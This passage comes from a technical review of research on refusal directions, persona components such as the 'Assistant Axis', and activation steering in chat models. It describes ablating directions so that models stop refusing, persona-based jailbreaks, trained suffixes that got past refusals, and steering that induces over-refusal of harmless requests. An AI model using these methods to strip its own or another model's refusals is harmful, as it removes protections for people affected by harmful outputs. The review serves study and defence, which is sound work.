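In Gemma, removing just the first component eliminated refusal. In Qwen, it took about ten components to reduce refusal to 6%. In Llama, removing 20 components reduced refusal to 10%, compared with 87% after removing 20 random directions. The random directions are a weak control here too, because ablating them removes little from the hidden states.

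A component's rank does not reliably indicate how much refusal depends on it, even when the data are changes made by training. In Llama, removing the first component alone lowered refusal to 84%, but removing the second alone left it at 99%. Removing the first five together left refusal at 92%, compared with 80% after removing three. Nakamura's results support a link between large changes and refusal across several models, but the study did not cover hypothetical framing or role-play.

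Other researchers apply SVD to the change in a model's weights instead of its hidden states. *LoX* (2025) defines the leading directions of this change as a "safety subspace" and hypothesises that later fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting them. A forum post, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, reports that the leading directions correspond to behaviours taught in fine-tuning, and that monitoring them detects hidden triggers almost perfectly.

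In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions are specific to safety. They took the leading directions of the weight change from general alignment or from safety training, then trained the models further on either mathematics problems or harmful replies. When they kept only the part of the new weight change that lay within the leading directions, models trained on mathematics solved more problems than with random directions that kept the same amount of the change, and models trained on harmful replies became more harmful. The leading directions therefore increased the effect of both kinds of training.

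Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting change that lay along the leading directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as with random directions, while mathematical ability fell faster. They conclude that the model's behaviour in general is sensitive to these directions.

Directions in weights and in hidden states are different objects, so this does not refute the labels at layer 14. But it suggests another possible reason why an ablation there succeeds. A large component of what safety fine-tuning changed may affect refusal because many behaviours depend on it, and measuring only refusal and perplexity would not show that the other behaviours depend on it too.

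## Role-play as the main difference between characters a model plays

The best evidence for a role-play component comes from *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and four colleagues. They recorded hidden states while models played hundreds of characters, whereas Pan and colleagues based their role-play label mainly on the word "ChatGPT" in a single prompt. In three models, Lu and colleagues found that the first component ran from dramatic or fantastical characters to professional ones, with the default assistant close to the professional end.

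### From characters to role vectors

Lu and colleagues used the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 characters, including an editor, a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They then followed the same steps for each character:

1. Claude wrote five system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) telling the model to play the character.
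2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses. One question was "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?"
3. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sorted the responses. In full role-play, the model took on the character and did not mention being an AI. In partial role-play, it still identified as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. The researchers discarded responses with no role-play.
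4. They averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens of the remaining responses, separately for full and partial role-play. These averages are the role vectors.

A character was kept if it had at least ten responses in either group. Many characters contributed two role vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", so there were 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. PCA on the centred role vectors gave the components.

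The researchers also collected 1,200 default responses to the same questions, some without a system prompt and others with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They projected the average of these responses onto the components afterwards.

Every character answers the same questions, so the subjects of the questions should mostly cancel out in a comparison of characters. The judge's filter weakens this control somewhat, because a role vector may average as few as ten responses, and a model may get fully into character more easily on some questions than on others.

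### Agreement between models

The number of components required to explain 70% of the variance between a model's role vectors was 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. Components from different models can't be compared directly, because the models' hidden states have different numbers of coordinates. Lu and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between a component and every role vector within each model, then correlated the resulting lists between models.

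The correlation for the first component was above 0.92 for every pair of models. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was only 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to both. The table lists some of the characters at the two ends of each component.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
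|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard ↔ engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster ↔ evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith ↔ interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second | chef, bartender, playwright ↔ synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, purist ↔ procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, swarm, hive ↔ teenager, amateur, fool |
| Third | archaeologist, collector, composer ↔ teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath ↔ hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger ↔ robot, mathematician, virus |

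Lu and colleagues interpret the first component as running from role-playing to assistant-like. They read the second as collective versus individual in Qwen and Llama, and as informal versus systematic in Gemma. They put question marks on their labels for the third, such as "empathetic" versus "blunt" for Qwen. They chose all the labels by inspecting lists like these, and they acknowledge that the later components would need steering experiments and quantitative tests.

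The lists for Gemma are slightly inconsistent. The main text lists the characters in the table under the chat model, but an appendix lists them under the base model and gives different ones for the chat model. In both sets, the first component has the bohemian and the bard at one end and the engineer at the other, so its label does not depend on which heading is right.

The default assistant's position is better evidence for that label. Each component was scaled from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme role vectors. The default was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end on each of the next nine. The PCA did not require the default to be near an end of the first component.

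### Playing a character or writing like one

The first component could still reflect how the characters write. Engineers, reviewers and the default assistant tend to write orderly explanatory prose, while bards and ghosts do not. A role vector averages over every token of the responses, so it could capture this difference in style.

Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma the responses that the chat model had written, computed new role vectors and ran PCA again. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. They conclude that the main differences between personas probably exist before chat training. However, the base model was only reading these responses, so the result shows that both models represent the same texts in much the same way. One would also expect this if the components reflected writing style.

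Style and topic contrasts would be useful controls here. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes both alongside its persona contrasts, in medicine, finance, sports and code.

### What the sample builds in

Lu and colleagues designed their data to vary by character. Their list includes many professions and many fantastical beings, so a large gap between those two groups was likely from the start.

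A more specific concern is that the separate vectors for full and partial role-play differ, by definition, in whether the model still presents itself as an AI, which is close to what the first component is supposed to measure. Qwen's 463 role vectors come from at most 275 characters, so at least 188 characters contributed both a full and a partial role-play vector. Partial role-play therefore makes up between 41% and 59% of the sample.

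A gap of size $D$ between two groups contributes $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance. Here $p(1-p)$ is at least 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the sample gives the contrast between full and partial role-play almost as much weight as it could. For Llama, at least 102 characters appear twice, so $p(1-p)$ is at least about 0.20. Running PCA on the full role-play vectors alone would show how much this weighting matters.

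Lu and colleagues also analysed 240 character traits. For each trait, such as "acerbic", they averaged the hidden states over responses to prompts that encouraged it and subtracted the average for prompts that discouraged it. They did not split these responses into full and partial role-play. The first component of the resulting vectors ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter, and its correlation between models was above 0.81, so the split does not create the whole pattern. But "composed" would describe the first end of this component as well as "assistant-like" does.

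The persona components are also less prominent in ordinary use. In 18,777 assistant responses from a public collection of chats, they explain between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in hidden states. If this counts all the components, a random space of the same size would explain about 5 to 10%. Lu and colleagues attribute the remaining variance, at least 66%, to content and syntax.

### Steering along the Assistant Axis

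For most of their causal tests, Lu and colleagues did not use the first component. They used a labelled contrast, which they call the Assistant Axis:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i^{\text{full}},$$

where $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average hidden state over the default responses and the $v_i^{\text{full}}$ are the $m$ role vectors for full role-play. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. At 0.71, only half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

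The first test measured how readily the models adopt a character. Lu and colleagues chose 50 characters near the assistant end, such as a lawyer and a debugger, because models usually play them while still identifying as an AI. They steered the models while asking questions such as "What is your name?" As a debugger, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. When steered away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

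All three models took on new identities more often when steered this way. Qwen tended to take on human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama took on both equally often. These changes are hard to explain by writing style alone. However, stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose, so the axis seems to control style also.

The second test used persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models responded harmfully to 65.3% to 88.5% of 1,100 such prompts. When the same kind of question was asked without the character, they responded harmfully 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

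Steering towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful responses, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering the other way slightly increased harmful responses.

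The comparison covers different steering strengths, but doesn't include random directions of the same length as the axis. That omission matters most for the slight increase, since Korznikov and colleagues found that random steering can also make models comply with harmful requests. A general disturbance to the model is less likely to explain a large fall in harmful responses when the model gives sensible answers instead.

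Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along axes taken from the corresponding chat models, while the base models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the completions describe therapists, consultants and similar roles more often, and a religious or spiritual purpose less often. The direction therefore already has an effect before chat training, but it shifts completions towards helpful human roles rather than AI assistants.

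### Limiting movement along the axis

Constant steering changes every response, including those that were already normal. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes a hidden state only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$. For a unit vector $v$ along the axis,

$$h' = h - \min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0)\,v.$$

With $\tau = 2$, a projection of $-1$ rises to 2, while a projection of 5 stays the same.

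They applied this at eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. The rate of harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the starting rates, at least a quarter of the jailbreaks still produced harmful responses. The researchers chose the layers and thresholds from many combinations, apparently using the same jailbreak sample, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts.

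The threshold was also stricter than the word "capping" suggests. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of projections in their collected responses. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter, so they seem to count percentiles from the assistant end, which would put about three quarters of the responses below the threshold. They also say that the average default response lies near the 25th percentile, so capping would alter many ordinary replies too.

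One example complicates the interpretation of the axis as role-play. In a jailbreak, Qwen was told to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

### The first component compared with the labelled contrast

An appendix repeats the main experiments with the first component in place of the contrast. Steering had similar effects on character adoption and jailbreaks, but Qwen invented human experiences more often, used mystical language less, and produced less nonsense at high steering strengths. Projections fell in the same way in conversations about philosophy and emotional problems.

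In both Qwen and Llama, capping along the first component reduced harmful responses less than capping along the contrast did. This does not quite match the main text, where Lu and colleagues call the contrast only "equally as effective" for their interventions.

The more serious difference appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the three main models. Its first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from the others, and the default assistant did not lie at one end. Steering the base model along this component gave ambiguous results, but steering it along the contrast worked. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast. A correlation of 0.92 across three models does not guarantee that a fourth model, even a closely related one, will have the same component.

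Later descriptions do not always distinguish the Assistant Axis from the first principal component. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), for example, treat them as the same in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical discussion of personas in language models. *The Assistant Axis* called the axis the leading component of persona space in its original abstract, but its abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims only that such an axis exists in the models' hidden states.

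### A different cast of characters

*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison, because it uses a similar procedure and the same 240 questions with different roles. Its 75 social roles form five levels: individuals (such as a worried parent), groups, organisations, institutions, and national and international figures (such as the president of the World Bank). Each role has one vector, and the PCA excluded the default assistant.

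They subtracted the average vector of the two lowest levels from that of the two highest and compared the result with the first component.

| Model | Variance explained by the first component | Cosine similarity with the low-to-high contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.0% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5% | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.2% | 0.96 |

Here the first component is social scale, and the default assistant lies near the middle of it or somewhat above. In Qwen3-32B, it falls at the 44th percentile of the roles, whereas Lu and colleagues found it at the very end of their first component in that model and two others. The model and the questions are the same, so the choice of characters very probably explains the difference.

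The two directions overlap a little. In the 8B models, the social-scale contrast has a cosine similarity of 0.23 (Qwen) and 0.35 (Llama) with the Assistant Axis. When Qin and colleagues removed the social-scale direction from the role vectors, the Assistant Axis was still nearly perpendicular to the largest remaining component. The earlier study had found a related distinction in Qwen and Llama, where the second component separated swarms and hives from teenagers and amateurs. With institutions in place of swarms, a similar distinction may have moved from the second component to the first.

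Qin and colleagues call social scale a "representational primitive", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They chose the roles to vary along this scale, and three of their five system prompts name the role's level. But the levels kept the same order under the other two prompts, so naming the level does not fully explain the order.

They also ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the level labels among the roles, built a new contrast from the shuffled labels, and checked how well it ordered those labels. The shuffled contrast did at least as well as the real one in 13% of shuffles for Qwen3-8B and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a contrast can order the examples that defined it almost regardless of what the labels mean. But the shuffled contrast was as similar to the first component as the real one was in only about 0.1% of shuffles,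 so that similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

Another of their experiments controls for writing style. They gave the model a role and then made it process a fixed default response, so the response text was the same for every role. The rank correlation between a role's level and its projection was still 0.93 for Qwen and 0.96 for Llama, so the assigned role affects the hidden states even when the response is identical. The same test with the 275 characters would show how much of the Assistant Axis reflects playing a character and how much reflects writing like one.

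Qin and colleagues steered along random directions and the Assistant Axis as controls, and neither reproduced the shift between individual and institutional answers. On 12 prompts about local matters, steering upwards raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rating from 2.00 to 3.17 on a five-point scale, and Qwen3-8B's from 2.17 to 2.67. Steering Llama downwards on general policy questions damaged 42.5% of its replies.

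### Other persona directions

The first component changes again when the personas include styles and moods. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026), it runs from a "Refusal" persona to a "Frustrated" one. The second component separates personas based on Chinese culture from those based on Indian culture, and the third separates writing with emoji from writing in capitals. Refusal can therefore lie at one end of a persona component because the set of personas includes one that refuses.

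The number of dimensions needed to describe persona space depends on which personas are included and how much variance must be retained. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) reports an effective rank of 1.85 to 3.74 for eight persona vectors. *PersonaManifold* (2026) uses about 2,000 detailed personas, such as "a conflict-averse pediatrician who prioritizes harmony", and keeps 200 to 500 components to retain 99% of the variance. This is compatible with the 4 to 19 components in the Assistant Axis study, which retain only 70%. *PersonaManifold* also treats persona space as curved, in which case straight components would describe it only approximately.

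Role vectors can also change a behaviour without pointing in the direction that researchers associate with it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares role vectors for critical characters with a direction built to control sycophancy. The role vectors achieved 68 to 98% of that direction's effect, although their cosine similarities with it were all below 0.17 in absolute value. Steering towards the scientist and contrarian characters reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, steering away from them did, so a character's name does not reliably predict what its vector will do in a new model.

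*Many Are My Names* (2026) measures how sparse-autoencoder features move a model between the assistant and other personas, along a contrast similar to the Assistant Axis. Adding any direction that already has a high cosine similarity with the axis moves the hidden state along it, whether or not the model responds. As a control, the study therefore uses random features to estimate this passive shift in later layers and compares the observed shift with that estimate.

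### Movement along the axis during conversations

Lu and colleagues also used the Assistant Axis to follow conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another language model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end during coding tasks and mostly did so during writing tasks. They moved away from it, a change the researchers call persona drift, when the user disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

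A reply's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual process. A regression on the meaning of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Some of this movement may therefore reflect the topic of conversation more than a lasting change of character.

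Distance from the assistant end partly predicts harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues had models play a character for one turn, then asked them a harmful question. The first reply's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, which accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. The character also mattered in ways the axis does not measure. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

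*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona changes in long coding sessions, casts doubt on whether moving a model back along the axis restores its behaviour. The researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along the axis that Lu and colleagues had released. As the steering strength increased, the projection returned towards its normal value, but the judge's score for the model's visible behaviour did not recover, and the rank correlation between projection and score was -0.80. The test used only four strengths, including zero, and steered only at layer 32, whereas capping in the same model worked at layers 46 to 53. The result does not rule out a causal role for the axis, but it shows that a model with a normal projection may not be behaving as it usually does.

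## The same behaviours measured with labelled examples

A researcher who thinks a principal component represents refusal can check by comparing it with a direction computed from labelled prompts. This is simplest if the behaviour has only one such direction. If it has several, a component could match one and be nearly perpendicular to the rest, so a low cosine similarity with any one labelled direction would be weak evidence that the component is unrelated to the behaviour. Researchers have closely studied whether refusal has one direction or several, but they have studied this less for role-play and hardly at all for hypothetical framing.

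### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the original case for a single direction, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the mean hidden states for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer, at each of the tokens that the chat template adds after the user's instruction. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens yields 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on a smaller set of new instructions and kept the one that best turned refusal off when ablated and on when added, while changing little else in the model's behaviour.

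Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction at all layers and token positions, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga can be dangerous.

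These results are strong because both interventions worked across many models. But the models refused almost all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so the difference of means could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Choosing the best of many candidates by its effect also shows that a controlling direction exists, but not that it is the only one.

One of the paper's results suggests that ablation did not fully remove the ability to refuse. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% without a system prompt but to only 4% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. In Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (79% without it and 78% with it).

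### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects instead of computing them from averages. They started from a random direction $r$ and adjusted it by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}.$$

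The first term is small if the model answers harmful requests when $r$ is ablated, and the second is small if the model refuses harmless requests when $r$ is added. The third penalises any change in the model's answers to harmless requests when $r$ is ablated. The weights $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the terms.

The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as, or better than, the difference of means, which is the usual baseline, and they had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7.

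The same search can look for several directions at once. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised sets of perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ so that every combination with non-negative weights also controlled refusal:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

These combinations form a cone. The researchers tested each cone by ablating 256 directions sampled from it, and found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The least effective directions in a cone became weaker as its dimension grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, success fell considerably beyond four dimensions.

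Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. If an MLP in layer 12 reads direction $a$ and writes along direction $b$, ablating $a$ in layer 10 reduces the projection onto $b$ from layer 12 onwards, even if $a \cdot b = 0$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect between the difference of means and an optimised direction orthogonal to it. They therefore looked for directions that met a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the other at any layer.

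Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately met the condition and still reduced refusal far more than random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together reduced refusal further, and ablating four or more reduced it more than ablating the difference of means. They conclude that several mechanisms contribute to refusal. The combined effect could also arise if each direction held a different part of one signal, since removing more parts would leave less of it.

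Wollschläger and colleagues created the target refusals and answers by adding or ablating the difference of means, then optimised every direction on the same targets. They acknowledge that this may prevent the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Directions found by optimisation are also the most prone to the subspace-patching illusion, so it matters whether ordinary text can change the hidden state along them. The researchers trained nonsense suffixes that reduced the projection onto one of the independent directions, and 36% of the resulting prompts got past the model's refusals. This shows that input text can change the hidden state along that direction. But they also trained the suffixes to elicit an answer, so the direction may not account for all of the 36%.

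### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a difference of means for each of 11 categories of refusal. Six involve safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two involve requests the model can't carry out, including those that treat it as a person, and two involve requests that are incomplete or whose answer can't be determined. The last is over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

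In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for the other categories.

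Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction and report that the effects were nearly identical. In Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. At that strength, the model refuses almost everything, which leaves little room for differences between directions. The directions for the four categories unrelated to safety reached this point more gradually. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception. Steering along it left refusals at 50% on harmful requests and 47% on harmless ones, compared with 50% on both without steering.

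The refusals differed more in wording than in number. One model was asked how to steal money from an old lady while being steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person. It said that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced "I can't understand what you're saying". A language model classified 25 steered replies per direction. All of Gemma's refusals along the direction for requests that treat it as a person cited the model's limitations, but the most common reason along the corresponding direction in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B was safety.

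Ablation gave less uniform results than steering. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the models no longer refused after ablation of one direction. The median and maximum are over the 11 categories, and the last row uses one direction computed from a mixture of prompts from all 11.

| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single category, median | 6.5% | 19.5% | 1.3% |
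| Single category, maximum | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The small effects of single categories are surprising, because Arditi and colleagues largely removed refusal from the same Qwen and Llama models with one direction. The two groups used different test prompts and selection procedures, which may explain part of the difference. Joad and colleagues also write that ablating their general safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while 30 to 50% of refusals unrelated to safety remained. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the same direction removes at most 14% of refusals.

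### How different directions can have the same effect

Suppose a later layer computes $w \cdot h$ for some fixed direction $w$, and the model refuses if the result exceeds a threshold. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, which changes the result by $\alpha\, w \cdot v$. Any direction $v$ at less than 90 degrees to $w$ therefore produces refusal if $\alpha$ is large enough, even though refusal depends only on the component of $h$ along $w$.

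Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with $w$. Any non-negative combination of them also has a similarity of at least 0.45, so a single readout direction is enough to produce a five-dimensional cone of steering directions.

Ablation is a harder test than steering. If the refusal signal in a hidden state lies along $w$, ablating one of the five directions removes only $0.45^2$, or 20%, of it. The directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' cones passed this test, which is better evidence for several mechanisms than steering alone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a 20% loss may be enough to bring the signal below the threshold, and the effects of ablation can build up over many layers.

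A similar calculation fits Joad and colleagues' results. Suppose each category's direction is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, with the two equally long and all the category-specific parts at right angles to $c$ and to each other:

$$d_i = c + s_i, \qquad \|c\|^2 = \|s_i\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Any two categories then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Steering along any of them moves the hidden state equally far along $c$, so they all raise refusals by the same amount, while $s_i$ can affect the wording. Ablating one $d_i$ removes only half of a signal that lies along $c$. Averaging the 11 directions mostly cancels the category-specific parts, and the average has a squared cosine similarity of

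$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/22} \approx 0.92$$

with $c$. Ablating the average therefore removes 92% of the signal, which would explain why the mixed direction works so much better. Joad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from sparse autoencoders, in which some features distinguish refused from answered prompts in many categories and others do so in only one or a few.

The shared part need not represent refusal, however. Ten of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison. If $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the average hidden states for two categories and $b$ is the average for the harmless pool, the similarity is

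$$\cos(m_i - b,\; m_j - b).$$

When the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle and the cosine is 0.5, whatever the prompts are about. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore roughly what we would expect from unrelated categories that share a comparison group. The steering and ablation effects are better evidence that the categories have something in common, although it could be described equally well as "refusal" or as "unlike the harmless pool". Comparing each category with its own matched harmless prompts would help to settle this.

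### Ignorance and safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design to compare refusals that admit ignorance, like those in Kazei's experiments, with refusals on safety grounds. The researchers built 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. A set might use the template "How can I find the phone number for [target]?", with a fictional or otherwise unknowable target in one prompt and a real but sensitive target in another. Each of these two prompts has a minimally changed control that the model can answer. The researchers kept only sets in which all six models they studied refused both of those prompts and answered both controls.

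Three of the six were ordinary chat models, and the others were versions that Son and colleagues had trained further on both kinds of refusal. For each kind, they subtracted each control's hidden state from that of its refused counterpart and averaged the differences. The two average directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. This is well above the typical value between Joad and colleagues' categories, even though each kind of refusal had its own controls, so it is stronger evidence for a shared component.

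Son and colleagues measured the size of that component by projecting each direction, scaled to unit length, onto the line halfway between the two. The projections were 0.92 to 0.95, which they take to mean that the common part dominates. But these numbers follow directly from the cosine similarity $c$, because the projection is always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Even two perpendicular directions would give 0.71, so 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. The squared cosine is easier to interpret because it is the fraction of each direction's squared length that lies along the other. For similarities of 0.70 to 0.79, that fraction is 49 to 63%.

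Son and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of refusal and tested them on the other. Classifiers trained on safety refusals separated ignorance refusals from their controls with 80 to 86% accuracy. Those trained on ignorance refusals were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal. However, the classifiers trained on ignorance refusals may rank the safety prompts correctly but have their thresholds in the wrong place. The AUC would distinguish between these explanations because, unlike accuracy, it depends only on the ranking.

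A component that matched the direction for safety refusals could therefore also pick up many admissions of ignorance. A test using only harmful prompts would not reveal this.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses to translate a sentence because it mentions poison gas is refusing a harmless task. Such cases can help separate refusal from harm. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*) studied them in Llama-3.1-8B, using tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and cipher decoding.

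Maskey and colleagues applied PCA separately to the hidden states for over-refusals and for refusals of harmful requests, then counted the components needed to explain 80% of the variance. Over-refusals consistently needed more components, and the first component explained more of the variance for harmful requests. They conclude that over-refusal occupies a higher-dimensional space and that no single direction can capture it.

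The number of components measures how varied each group's hidden states are, and the prompts may explain much of the gap. The over-refusals come from several tasks with different instructions, and the researchers' own analysis shows the task is the main source of structure in the middle layers. Cluster separation was scored from -1 to 1. Tasks scored 0.45 at layer 12, while refused and answered prompts within a task never scored above 0.17. Four well-separated tasks would add as many as three components to the over-refusal group even if every refusal shifted the hidden state in the same way. A more direct test would compute the refused-minus-answered difference within each task and compare those differences.

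Maskey and colleagues computed such differences and report that they were small and varied between tasks. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. Ablating the harmful-request direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but had a smaller effect on over-refusals. Steering separately for each task removed over-refusals entirely and preserved more refusals of harmful requests.

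A classifier could tell the two kinds of refusal apart perfectly from the earliest layers. The researchers note that this may only mean the prompts used different words and came from different datasets.

Researchers usually find the refusal direction by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harmfulness and refusal. For Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues also compared refused with answered prompts while holding harmfulness fixed.

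| Contrast | Cosine similarity with the usual direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refused minus answered | 0.47 |
| Harmless prompts, refused minus answered | 0.10 |

Both values should be high if the usual direction represented refusal alone, and about 0.71 if it were an equal mixture of a harm direction and a single refusal direction at right angles to each other. The two contrasts also had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, so they give largely different directions for refusal even when harm is constant. Noise can explain only a little of this difference, because separate estimates of the harmless contrast had an average similarity of 0.77. The similarity was higher, at 0.39, when Joad and colleagues took the usual direction from a different dataset.

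The direction usually used to measure refusal therefore seems to encode a good deal about harm as well. Pan and colleagues' first component was described sometimes as refusal and sometimes as harm, so even a high similarity with the refusal direction would not have shown which label was right.

### A compliant persona and refusal

A model's role can affect whether it refuses, but the directions for role and refusal may still differ. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) compared these directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They obtained a "compliant persona" direction by taking the difference between the models' average hidden states when instructed to be compliant and when instructed to be the opposite. They computed the refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, and a version of the Assistant Axis from prompts that elicit or disrupt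 the default assistant. The table shows the cosine similarities at layer 20.

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | -0.180 | -0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | 0.100 | 0.127 |
| Refusal and Assistant Axis | -0.118 | -0.060 |

The similarity between each of the three directions and a random direction never exceeded 0.042 in absolute value, so most values in the table are clearly larger than chance, though still small. Refusal and the Assistant Axis share about 1.4% of their squared length in Llama and 0.4% in Qwen. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering towards the assistant made harmful answers much rarer while barely increasing refusals. In these two models, at least, a component that matched the main difference between characters would not also be a refusal component.

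Zhong and Li then steered the models along the compliant direction at layer 20 on 313 harmful prompts. In some tests, they also added the refusal direction or ablated the persona direction at another layer.

| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Same, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
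| Same, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
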